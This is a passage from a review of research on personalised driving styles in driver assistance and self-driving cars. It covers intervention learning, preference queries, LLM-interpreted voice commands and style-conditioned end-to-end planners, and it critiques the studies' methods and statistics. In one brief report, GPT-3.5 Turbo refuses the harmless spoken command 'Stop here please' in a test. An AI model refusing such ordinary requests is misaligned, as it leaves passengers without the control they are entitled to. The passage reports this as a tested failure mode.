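1. It stretches the intervention backwards to allow for the driver's delay. A point at distance d moves to d − 0.5 × (d_end − d), where d_end is the place where the driver released the pedal. The end stays where it is, and the start moves back by half the length of the intervention, but by no more than the car covers in 3 seconds. Near sharp bends, the algorithm stretches less, for safety.
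2. It removes the jump in speed at the new starting point. To do this, it adds the difference between the car's actual speed there and the speed at which the intervention began. This addition shrinks evenly to zero by the end of the intervention.
3. It averages the result with the system's own speed profile to allow for overcorrection.
4. It smooths the average with a filter that fits short curves through neighbouring points.
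5. It uses the smoothed profile as the system's own profile on the next drive, where the driver can correct it again.

In an example with invented speeds, the limit drops from 80 to 60 km/h at the 280-metre mark. The car has slowed to 68 km/h at 200 metres when the driver presses the accelerator. It is doing 72 km/h at 240 metres and 70 km/h at 280 metres, where the driver releases the pedal. The intervention is 80 metres long, so its start moves back 40 metres, which the car covers in about two seconds. The intervention's midpoint moves from 240 to 220 metres.

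| Position after stretching | System's profile | Driver's speed | After removing the jump | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 m | 72 km/h | 68 km/h | 72 km/h | 72 km/h |
| 220 m | 66 km/h | 72 km/h | 74 km/h | 70 km/h |
| 280 m | 60 km/h | 70 km/h | 70 km/h | 65 km/h |

Before smoothing, the new profile brakes later and more gently than the old one up to the sign, and passes it 5 km/h over the limit. Unlike the original system, the adaptive one can exceed the limit, so it would need a separate rule to keep it legal.

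Averaging relies on a guess about how much people overcorrect. If the driver wanted to pass the sign at 65, one correction is enough. If they wanted 70, they have to press the pedal again on the next drive, which raises the profile to 67.5, and again on the one after that, with each drive halving the remaining difference. The algorithm copies changes of the set speed without averaging, presumably because a driver who selects a speed wants exactly that speed.

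The algorithm learns a speed for each place rather than the weights of a reward function, so it can't predict what the driver would want on an unfamiliar road. Schwager and colleagues chose this approach because their earlier analysis had found that drivers consistently correct the car in certain bends but not in similar ones. A single weight for speed in bends couldn't represent this difference. Perhaps drivers respond to something other than the shape of the bend, such as how far ahead they can see.

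### Forty-three drivers on a simulated country road

Schwager and colleagues tested the algorithm on a moving platform with 43 people who regularly used driver assistance. The route was a curvy 4.5-kilometre road that took about three and a half minutes, and the system could handle any traffic situation on it. Participants first drove three times with the base system, which forgets every correction, and then three times with the adaptive one. They could intervene on the first two drives with each system, but on the third they only experienced the result. The adaptive system had already learned from one of the base drives before they tried it.

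General satisfaction rose from 3.69 with the base system to 4.27 with the adaptive one, on a scale from 1 to 5. Satisfaction with the speed profile rose from 3.06 to 4.14, and 40 of the 43 participants rated the adaptive profile higher. Participants intervened during 54.7 percent of driving time with the base system and 23.0 percent with the adaptive one. All three differences were statistically significant.

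Part of the fall in interventions comes from how the researchers counted them. Suppose a driver likes to drive 5 km/h over the limit on straight stretches that make up 40 percent of the driving time. With the base system, the driver has to enter this setting on every drive, and it counts as an intervention for as long as it is active. The adaptive system restores the setting by itself, and the researchers counted only new inputs. The share of driving time counted as intervention therefore falls from 40 percent to zero, even though the car travels at the same speed.

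The share of time with a changed set speed fell from 39.8 to 12.4 percent, but this mostly shows that drivers didn't undo the settings the system remembered. Time on the pedals is a fairer measure, because the researchers counted it the same way for both systems. It still fell by almost half, from 22.3 to 12.0 percent.

The fixed order is harder to correct for. Participants had driven the route five times, including two practice drives, before they tried the adaptive system, so they may have grown used to the road or tired of correcting the car. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the adaptive system needed interventions to learn from. But one more drive with the base system at the end would have taken less than four minutes and shown whether satisfaction fell again.

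The researchers also recruited participants internally and told them that the systems adjusted to drivers' preferences in some way. Many worked out during the drives how the adaptive system learned, and some may have wanted it to succeed. Goodwill and familiarity alone seem unlikely to have led 40 of 43 people to prefer its speed profile, but they could have made the improvement look larger than it was.

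Participants complained most often that the system didn't show them what it had learned. The display might show a speed limit and a set speed of 70 while the car drove faster or slower because of an earlier correction. Several people rated the base system higher overall for this reason, even though they preferred the adaptive system's speed profile. They suggested an icon or a short text to explain such behaviour.

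The adaptive system also learned from accidental interventions, and the affected drivers found it difficult and irritating to undo what it had learned. This may be partly due to averaging, since each pedal correction removes only about half of the error. Schwager and colleagues propose sorting interventions by cause and learning only from those that a driver repeats in the same place. This would filter out most accidental interventions, but drivers would have to make the same correction several times before the car responded.

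### Asking before the driver has to act

A program that learns from interventions has to wait until the driver objects. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh instead let the program ask a question during the drive. The car has five possible actions on the highway, and the user says which of two they would prefer at that moment.

The program asks only if the answer is likely to improve what the car does next:

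value of asking = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

This follows the paper's verbal explanation rather than its printed formula. The formula finds the best action separately for each possible preference before averaging, so it would give every question a value of zero.

Suppose the car is behind a slow vehicle and its user is equally likely to be cautious or assertive. In this invented example, slowing down is worth 10 points to a cautious user and 5 to an assertive one, while overtaking is worth 4 to a cautious user and 9 to an assertive one. Without asking the user, the car should slow down, for an average of 7.5 points. If it asks and the answer reveals the user's preference for certain, it can slow down for a cautious user and overtake for an assertive one. That raises the average to 9.5, so the question is worth 2 points. Once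 the car is 95 percent sure that the user is cautious, the same question is worth only 0.2 points.

The program asks a question only if the question is worth more than a threshold the researchers set. Lowering the threshold leads to more questions and better driving. When a simulated user answered, the program drove better than one that asked at random and one that asked whenever it was uncertain, while asking a similar number of questions or fewer.

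In the website study with 22 people, the program asked 8.2 questions on average and never repeated a question immediately. The one that asked when uncertain averaged 10.3 questions, 8.5 of them immediate repeats. Among participants who cared more about speed than about lanes, the car's average speed was 8 percent off their preferred speed with this program, compared with 15 percent for the program that asked when uncertain and 11 percent for the random one. Participants also rated this program's questions as better timed. They rated it higher than the program that asked when uncertain on whether the car drove as they wanted, but that difference could have been due to chance.

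Myers and colleagues asked participants to express consistent preferences, which real passengers may not do. They also assume that users answer immediately, which they concede may be unrealistic in city traffic. A passenger who takes four seconds to decide whether the car should overtake may answer after the gap has closed. The researchers suggest predicting useful questions several steps in advance.

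The threshold also has to reflect how much a question bothers the passenger, which this experiment didn't measure directly. In *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when a car should speak to its passengers, participants rated whether each message unnecessarily interrupted what they were doing.

### Telling the car what to change

The Porsche commuters explained their corrections aloud, but only for the researchers. A car that understood speech could learn from these explanations as well as from their use of the pedal. In *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested spoken requests to a system called Talk2Drive in a real car, a Lexus with a person in the driver's seat who could take over. *LLM4AD*, an overview of language models for driving by Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024), lists 31 systems and describes only Talk2Drive's evaluation as "real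 world".

Talk2Drive turns the driver's speech into text and sends it to GPT-4, a large language model that runs on remote computers. The model also receives a description of the situation, including the weather, the speed limit and the speed of the car ahead. It then writes a short program that changes the car's target speed and how it follows its path. The car rejects programs with an invalid format or a target speed above the speed limit.

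The researchers tested Talk2Drive on a proving ground with a highway and an intersection, and in a car park. They sorted requests by how directly drivers expressed them. "Drive as fast as you can" is direct, "You are driving too conservatively" is a strong hint, and "I feel a bit motion-sick right now" is a mild one. They compared Talk2Drive with a system that reacted only to keywords such as "accelerate" or "left". Drivers didn't know which system they were using and took over when they were dissatisfied. The table shows the share of trials in which drivers took over, first for the keyword system and then for Talk2Drive.

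| Scenario | Direct request | Strong hint | Mild hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 33% → 7% | 63% → 20% | 77% → 31% |
| Intersection | 33% → 11% | 71% → 29% | 48% → 21% |
| Car park | 7% → 0% | 20% → 0% | 67% → 24% |

These are large improvements, but a keyword system is unlikely to interpret a remark about motion sickness correctly. The comparison mainly shows that GPT-4 can interpret what drivers say, which is different from learning what a particular driver likes. The paper also doesn't state how many people took part.

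In a smaller test in the car park, Talk2Drive came closer to learning a preference. It can store each request with the program it wrote and the driver's comment afterwards, such as "a little bit too fast". It then uses this record to interpret the next request. With this memory, the takeover rates of three drivers fell from 14 to 7 percent, from 23 to 8 percent and from 29 to 18 percent. These figures may reflect very few takeovers, since a fall from 14 to 7 percent could mean one takeover in 14 trials instead of two.

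Doing what the driver asks can also reduce safety margins. When the car didn't yield at the intersection, the time to collision was 0.94 seconds, below the researchers' minimum of 1.5 seconds. That figure comes from the paper's results table and contradicts its text, which puts the time above the minimum. Human drivers weren't much better, at 1.14 seconds.

GPT-4 took about 1.6 seconds to respond, and speech recognition added another 0.3. At 100 km/h, the car travels 53 metres in that time. The delay doesn't matter for a request to drive more gently, but it is too long for a request to brake.

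In *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) put a smaller model in the car itself to avoid depending on an internet connection. The model also receives the camera image and retrieves the driver's most similar past requests from memory. Some of the numbers it produces are weights in a cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed) on steering errors and on how strongly the car uses its controls, so a sentence from the driver replaces a series of comparison queries. The weights affect only how the car follows a planned path, not which path it plans. The researchers report up to 76.9 percent fewer takeovers in a real car.

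The model learned what requests mean from examples in which the researchers had paired traffic scenes with aggressive, moderate and conservative instructions and suitable control settings. Until a driver gives feedback, its response to "aggressive" therefore reflects what the researchers meant by the word.

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) ran Talk2Drive's published code on a laptop rather than in a car, and tested it with four language models. They spoke 30 commands to each. The average delay, including speech recognition, was 1.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.1 with GPT-5.2 and 3.7 with Claude Opus 4.5. One response from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, took 105 seconds. All four models have newer successors, so these delays may be out of date.

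Some of the errors matter for any system that learns from speech. In one run, the speech recogniser heard "You drive too aggressively" as "drive too aggressively", which turns a complaint into something like an order. In another, it produced no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the language model chose to move left. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Stop here please" by saying it couldn't assist with the request. Feakins and colleagues meant to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. If a memory like Talk2Drive's stored a misheard complaint, the mistake could also affect later drives, as the accidental pedal presses did in the simulator.

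## Driving-style tests for models that drive from camera images

In the experiments with spoken requests, conventional software drove the car, and a language model adjusted the car's settings. Conventional software uses one program to detect other road users, another to predict where they will go, and a third to plan a trajectory. An end-to-end driving model does all of this with a single neural network. It takes in camera images, often along with other sensor data, and produces a trajectory or commands for the steering and pedals.

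Driving style is harder to specify in an end-to-end model. With a weighted-sum reward, researchers can make a car keep more distance from other cars by changing one weight. An end-to-end model may contain billions of adjustable numbers, and no short list of them represents the user's preferences.

The usual training also hides differences between people, because the network learns to reproduce recordings of many drivers. Suppose half of them speed up to 60 km/h to pass a slow car and the rest stay behind it at 40. A network that minimises its average squared error will output 50, a speed none of the drivers chose. Some newer models generate several trajectories and pick one, but they still need a basis for picking the one a particular passenger would like.

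Researchers therefore add an input for style, such as a label, a number, a description of the user or an instruction in words. They can also retrain part of the network on one person's driving.

### Three labels for 30,000 clips

Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *StyleDrive*, sorted nearly 30,000 short recordings from real roads in the United States and Singapore into aggressive, normal and conservative driving. Software did most of the labelling:

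1. A program used detailed maps to assign each clip to one of eleven kinds of scene, such as a lane change or a crosswalk.
2. A model that answers questions about videos added details, such as whether there was a car ahead.
3. Rules for each kind of scene turned the car's speed, acceleration and distance from others into a label. At a crosswalk, for example, an average speed below about 2 m/s counted as conservative.
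4. The video model also gave each clip a label of its own.
5. A clip became aggressive if either source called it aggressive, conservative only if both called it conservative, and normal otherwise. People reviewed the difficult cases.

The last step favours the aggressive label. For example, if each source independently called 10 percent of clips aggressive and 10 percent conservative, the final labels would be 19 percent aggressive and 1 percent conservative. The real imbalance is smaller but in the same direction, with 32.4 percent of lane changes labelled aggressive and 12.7 percent labelled conservative. Hao and colleagues chose this step because each source caught aggressive driving that the other missed, while the video model often confused conservative driving with normal driving.

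Each label describes a clip rather than a driver. *Driving Like Yourself* notes that the dataset doesn't identify its drivers, so the same person may be aggressive in one clip and conservative in another.

Hao and colleagues then trained four model designs that plan a trajectory, each with and without the label as an extra input. The simplest, AD-MLP, uses only the car's own motion, not images. TransFuser combines camera images with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. WoTE predicts how the scene will develop as seen from above, and DiffusionDrive refines rough candidate trajectories step by step.

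The test replays recorded scenes, in which other road users keep to their recorded paths whatever the car does. The score covers collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress, and Hao and colleagues adapted the last three to style. In an aggressive clip, a predicted collision must be at least 0.8 seconds away, and in a conservative one at least 1.2 seconds. The comfort limits on acceleration are 20 percent looser for aggressive clips and 20 percent tighter for conservative ones. Progress depends on how far the car travels in four seconds compared with the recorded driver:

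progress score = max(1 − 1.2 × [(car's distance − driver's distance) / tolerance]², 0)

If the driver covered 30 metres, the tolerance is 6 metres. A car that covers either 27 or 33 metres scores 0.7. The recorded distance always counts as correct, even if a passenger would have preferred the slower ride.

With the label, the overall score rose from 79.3 to 84.1 for DiffusionDrive, from 78.1 to 81.1 for TransFuser and from 79.6 to 81.4 for WoTE. The score fell from 63.7 to 60.0 for AD-MLP, which receives no information about the scene. Hao and colleagues take the improvements as strong evidence that the labels are valid.

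Their control experiment weakens this conclusion. When they gave DiffusionDrive the label "conservative" for every clip, it still scored 83.9, keeping 4.6 of the 4.8 points it had gained, even though the label was wrong for most clips. The labels may have helped mainly during training, by accounting for why drivers did different things in similar scenes.

The planned trajectories also came closer to the recorded ones, with DiffusionDrive's average error falling from 1.17 to 1.00 metres. But the labels come from the recorded motion, probably including the seconds that the model has to predict. If a crosswalk clip is labelled conservative because the car averaged less than 2 m/s, the label gives the model information about the speed of the trajectory it has to predict.

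*Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the labels mostly reflected speed and surroundings. The median speed in the conservative clips was 0.45 m/s, and in 77.5 percent of them the car was moving at less than 2 m/s. Many of these cars were presumably waiting at a light or in a queue, so their low speed is weak evidence about the driver. Once the researchers had accounted for the scene, the labels explained only another 3.7 percent of the variation in how harshly the cars accelerated and braked.

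The same calculation gave 23.2 percent for the driver's identity, but most of the 16 "drivers" in that comparison were other driving models. The result shows that driving models have consistent habits, but it doesn't measure how much people differ.

### A slider from conservative to aggressive

*STAGE* replaces the three labels with a continuous style value from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive), which the user sets with a slider. It is a borderline case here because its image input is a map rather than a camera view. It also takes in the recent movements of nearby vehicles and readings from the car's sensors, and it outputs a planned trajectory and commands for the steering, accelerator and brake.

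The researchers collected the training data in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and told the drivers to vary their style. The network learns a style value from pairs of recorded actions. It uses the standard choice model for comparison queries, but to predict which driving is more aggressive rather than which driving a person would prefer.

In these experiments, the researchers used a rule to compare actions because human judges would have cost too much. An action gets points for speed and for pressing the accelerator. If another vehicle is within 20 metres, the action also gets points for being close to it and for straying from the lane line. The action with more points counts as more aggressive. Although the researchers call this preference learning, the network learns only their definition of aggressiveness. Users could change the rule or supply human judgements instead.

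Much of what a driver does, such as turning the wheel to stay on a roundabout, has nothing to do with style. During training, a separate set of numbers represents these patterns. When the car drives itself, the researchers set these numbers to zero, which stands for the most typical pattern, and the user controls only the style value.

With higher values, the car planned faster left turns and overtook vehicles it would otherwise have followed. Over 20 random simulated scenarios, the model safely completed an average of 92.1 percent of the distance, compared with 78.6 percent for a similar model with three discrete styles and 83.4 percent for one without style control. But results varied so much between scenarios that the lead over the model without style control could easily be due to chance.

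The test of how well the car matches a person's style is circular. The researchers use their network to compute the style values of a recorded human drive, feed those values into the model, and then use the same network to measure the resulting drive. They report that the two sequences of style values correlate more closely than with discrete styles. This shows that the model follows the network's scale, but the driver may not agree with it.

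The researchers concede that the same style value may feel different in different situations. One value may make the car accelerate fully from a standstill but turn slowly at an intersection, so the user might have to keep moving the slider.

### Learning from one person's drives

*Driving Like Yourself* retrains the model on each user's own driving, because it considers coarse labels and spoken requests too imprecise. Fifty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive four routes of about one kilometre each in CARLA, a program that simulates towns and traffic. They drove two of the routes eight times and the other two twice, totalling 55 hours. The repetitions let the researchers separate a person's habits from what they happened to do on one drive.

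The model is a version of DiffusionDrive, which plans a trajectory from sensor data and the car's recent movements. The researchers first trained it on general driving, then trained a small second network to describe any trajectory by ten style measurements. The candidates included time to collision and lane changes per kilometre, and the researchers chose the ten on which drivers differed most. Finally, they retrained only the last part of the driving model, so that the style measurements of its trajectories came closer to the user's.

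The researchers report a close match between learned and recorded styles, but this result is for the small network. It shows that the network measures style accurately, but does not show that the car drives like its user.

To compare the car with its user, the researchers treat each one's drives as a set of style measurements and compute how much the sets differ:

MMD² = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

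style score = 1 / (1 + MMD)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the average similarity is 0.9 within each set and 0.7 between them, MMD² is 0.4, MMD is 0.63 and the style score is 0.61. Identical sets score 1. Similarities range from 0 to 1, so MMD can't exceed 1.41 and the score can't fall below 0.41. A score of 0.61 is therefore only about a third of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest.

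Drives by the same person had an average style score of 0.941, and drives by different people averaged 0.681. The model scored 0.665 against the users it was meant to imitate before retraining and 0.680 afterwards. If these figures are comparable, the retrained model resembled its user about as much as another person did. Retraining closed only about 5 percent of the gap between the original model's score and the same-person score.

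The improvement was small, but scores rose for 84 percent of drivers on one route and 76 percent on the other. Retraining on the aggressive, normal or conservative group closest to each driver gave scores of 0.61 to 0.62, lower than without retraining.

The researchers also ran a preference study with 50 participants. Of these, 76 percent preferred the personalised model to the original on the first route, and 72 percent did on the second. Majorities of 38 and 36 out of 50 are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the main paper doesn't give the question participants answered, or specify whether they were the same 50 people who supplied the driving data.

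The study would be direct evidence about personal preference if each participant chose between the original model and one trained on their own driving. If the retrained model was trained on someone else's driving, participants may have just liked better driving. Retraining also raised the model's general driving score on these routes from 58.2 to 70.1, so people could have preferred the retrained model without noticing any resemblance to a particular driver. Letting each participant choose between a model trained on their own driving and one trained on another participant's would have separated the two explanations.

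### A user profile and an instruction

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates a person's long-term habits from what they want at the moment. Its model receives the front camera view, the car's speed and other motion data, the route, a written profile of the user, and an instruction such as "I'm in a rush". A base network plans the drive, and another part of the model adjusts the planned speed and steering to suit the user.

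The data came from thirty people, who each filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, then drove 20 scenarios in CARLA with a wheel and pedals. The scenarios included merging, overtaking, and braking for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car.

To learn long-term habits, one network turns a person's profile into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a stretch of their driving. Training makes the two lists more similar when they belong to the same person and less similar when they don't. The researchers then reward the driving model for driving like the person whose profile it receives.

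They also create artificial examples so that different profiles lead to clearly different driving. They pair one driver's action with the profile of the least similar driver and scale the action by the ratio of the two drivers' averages. The ratio printed in the paper seems to be inverted, because it would pair a gentle driver's profile with harder acceleration.

A new user only has to fill in the questionnaire, but the model then has to predict their driving style from their background, a connection it learned from only 25 drivers. Two people with similar answers would get similar driving, even if one drives much more cautiously than the other.

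For the short-term instructions, the researchers return to a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort. The language model GPT-5 takes the instruction and a description of the scene, and proposes the three weights, a preferred speed, a minimum time to collision and limits on acceleration and steering. Experts then revise these values. For example, "I'm in a rush" should raise the weight on efficiency and the preferred speed. No user has answered a comparison query or corrected the car, so the weights reflect GPT-5's and the experts' interpretation of the instruction.

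The instructions changed how the car drove. It averaged 7.7 m/s and took 27 seconds per trip when told to be aggressive, compared with 6.2 m/s and 47 seconds when told to be conservative. The base model without this training hardly changed its speed, averaging 7.7 m/s with the aggressive instruction and 7.2 m/s with the conservative one.

To test the long-term part, the researchers grouped drivers by their recorded driving and checked whether the car's driving fell into the right group for each profile. The test used 12 routes, three for each of four kinds of scenario. The car's driving fell into the right group on 92 percent of the routes (11 of 12) for two drivers from the training data and on 83 percent (10 of 12) for two new drivers. This is a good result for the new drivers, but it shows only that the car matched the driver's group, not the individual driver.

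### Imitating, recognising and preferring

Most of the scores above measure how closely the car's driving matches a recording. *STAGE* states the assumption behind such scores, that people would expect a self-driving car's style to closely resemble their own habits. But in Basu and colleagues' 2017 study, passengers on average preferred a more defensive style than their own.

Wang and colleagues also used human judges, but mainly to test whether people could recognize a driver's style in the car's imitation. Ten people compared the driver's recordings with the imitation and rated their similarity from 1 to 10. Average ratings for the same four drivers ranged from 7.8 to 8.7. The paper doesn't describe these judges as the drivers themselves, and a high similarity rating doesn't show that a judge would want to be driven that way.

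Another five judges watched clips of the car driving under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions. They rated each clip from 0 to 10 on how well it matched its instruction, also considering efficiency, comfort and how safe the driving looked. All five rated *Drive My Way* above a model with three style labels, and that model above the base model, in every kind of scenario.

In all four kinds of scenario and for all three models, the first and fourth judges rated conservative clips highest and aggressive ones lowest. The second and fifth did the opposite, and the third always rated neutral clips highest. Such a consistent pattern would be surprising if they had judged only whether the car followed its instruction. Their own taste probably influenced their ratings, making them a less reliable test of recognition. The pattern also suggests that even five people disagree about which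 style they like, but the researchers didn't ask them that directly.

In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) did ask the people whose driving their system had learned. The system works from the speeds and positions of vehicles, not from camera images, so it avoids much of the difficulty of end-to-end driving. It represents each person's style as three numbers. The researchers trained it on driving by 30 people, who also answered a questionnaire about aggressive driving. They used the answers to work out how to shift the three numbers to make a style more aggressive or more cautious.

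Another 24 people then drove on a highway with light traffic in a simulator with a moving platform. Afterwards, each rode along with four versions of their own driving style: a direct imitation, a more aggressive one, a more cautious one, and one about as aggressive as their own but different in other ways. They rated each version for trust, competence, intelligence and discomfort.

More than 20 percent of participants preferred the aggressive version to the imitation, and more than 25 percent preferred the cautious one. Conscientious people tended to favour the cautious version, while people who described themselves as fast drivers gave the aggressive one relatively high ratings. The study had 24 participants and tested many correlations, so these links are only suggestions for further research, as Schrum and colleagues acknowledge. But when someone prefers the cautious version, researchers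 learn which way to change the imitation, which they can't learn from an imitation score.

| Study | How style enters | Who judged the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | One of three labels | No passengers, only scores |
| *STAGE* | A number from −1 to 1 | No passengers, only scores |
| *Driving Like Yourself* | Retraining on a user's drives | 50 people, possibly not the recorded drivers |
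| Wang and colleagues | A profile and an instruction | 10 judges of similarity and 5 of instructed style |
| Schrum and colleagues | Three numbers learned from a user's drives | The 24 people whose driving the system had copied |

None of the four newer studies clearly reports that people rated a car that had learned from them. Two of the studies recorded identified drivers at a steering wheel, and their researchers could have run such a test without much difficulty by inviting the same drivers back to watch the resulting car or ride in it.

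### What happens to safety when the style changes

The two studies that tested the same model with different style settings found that aggressive driving was somewhat less safe. The table gives DiffusionDrive's scores when it received the same label for every clip (Hao and colleagues) and the results for different instructions (Wang and colleagues). Wang and colleagues' driving score combines how much of a route the car completes with penalties for errors, and their success rate is the share of routes it completes properly. Higher is better in every row.

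| Score | Aggressive | Normal or neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, avoiding collisions | 97.4 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Hao and colleagues, time to collision | 92.0 | 92.2 | 95.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, driving score | 79.5 | 82.0 | 82.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, success rate | 67.4% | 71.0% | 71.6% |

Because the collision scores are close to their maximum of 100, even a small difference between styles can be a sizable share of the points lost. The conservative setting lost 1.8 points, about a third less than the 2.6 lost by the aggressive one.

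Averages can also hide a large effect on one user. In emergency braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction lowered the driving score from 95.1 to 84.0 with one driver's profile, but only from 98.6 to 96.7 with another's. The first profile already led to fast driving, so the instruction may have pushed the car past what it could handle. Limiting the instruction alone wouldn't prevent this, because the risk also depends on the profile.

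Wang and colleagues also tested a version that used the same three reward weights for every instruction. Its driving score was about 82 for all styles, but its average speed hardly changed either. A stable score is therefore reassuring about safety only if the car's behaviour changes with the instruction.

In *Driving Like Yourself*, personalisation improved the driving score but slightly lowered the success rate on the participants' routes, from 98.9 to 98.4 percent. On a harder standard test, the success rate rose from 13.3 to 15.5 percent. The personalised model was therefore no worse than the original overall, but both failed most of the routes in the harder test.

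Zheng and colleagues found that a harsher style can score better. They trained their model to copy other driving models and could set the strength of each copied style from 0 to 1. At full strength, the harshest style raised the overall score from 0.912 to 0.941 and the score for avoiding collisions from 98.8 to 99.5. The smoothest style lowered them to 0.903 and 97.5.

This doesn't mean that harsh driving is safer. The model that supplied the harsh style was also a better driver on this test than the one that supplied the smooth style, and the copies may have learned some of its skill as well as its style. A separate program also chose the best of 16 candidate trajectories each time, which could have filtered out dangerous ones. Since other road users followed their recorded paths, the test couldn't show whether the harsher driving would have made them brake or swerve.

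As the driving style grew harsher, the car's typical peak acceleration rose from 0.5 to 2.7 m/s², a difference a passenger would feel. The comfort score stayed at 100 because it measures only whether the motion stays within fixed limits.
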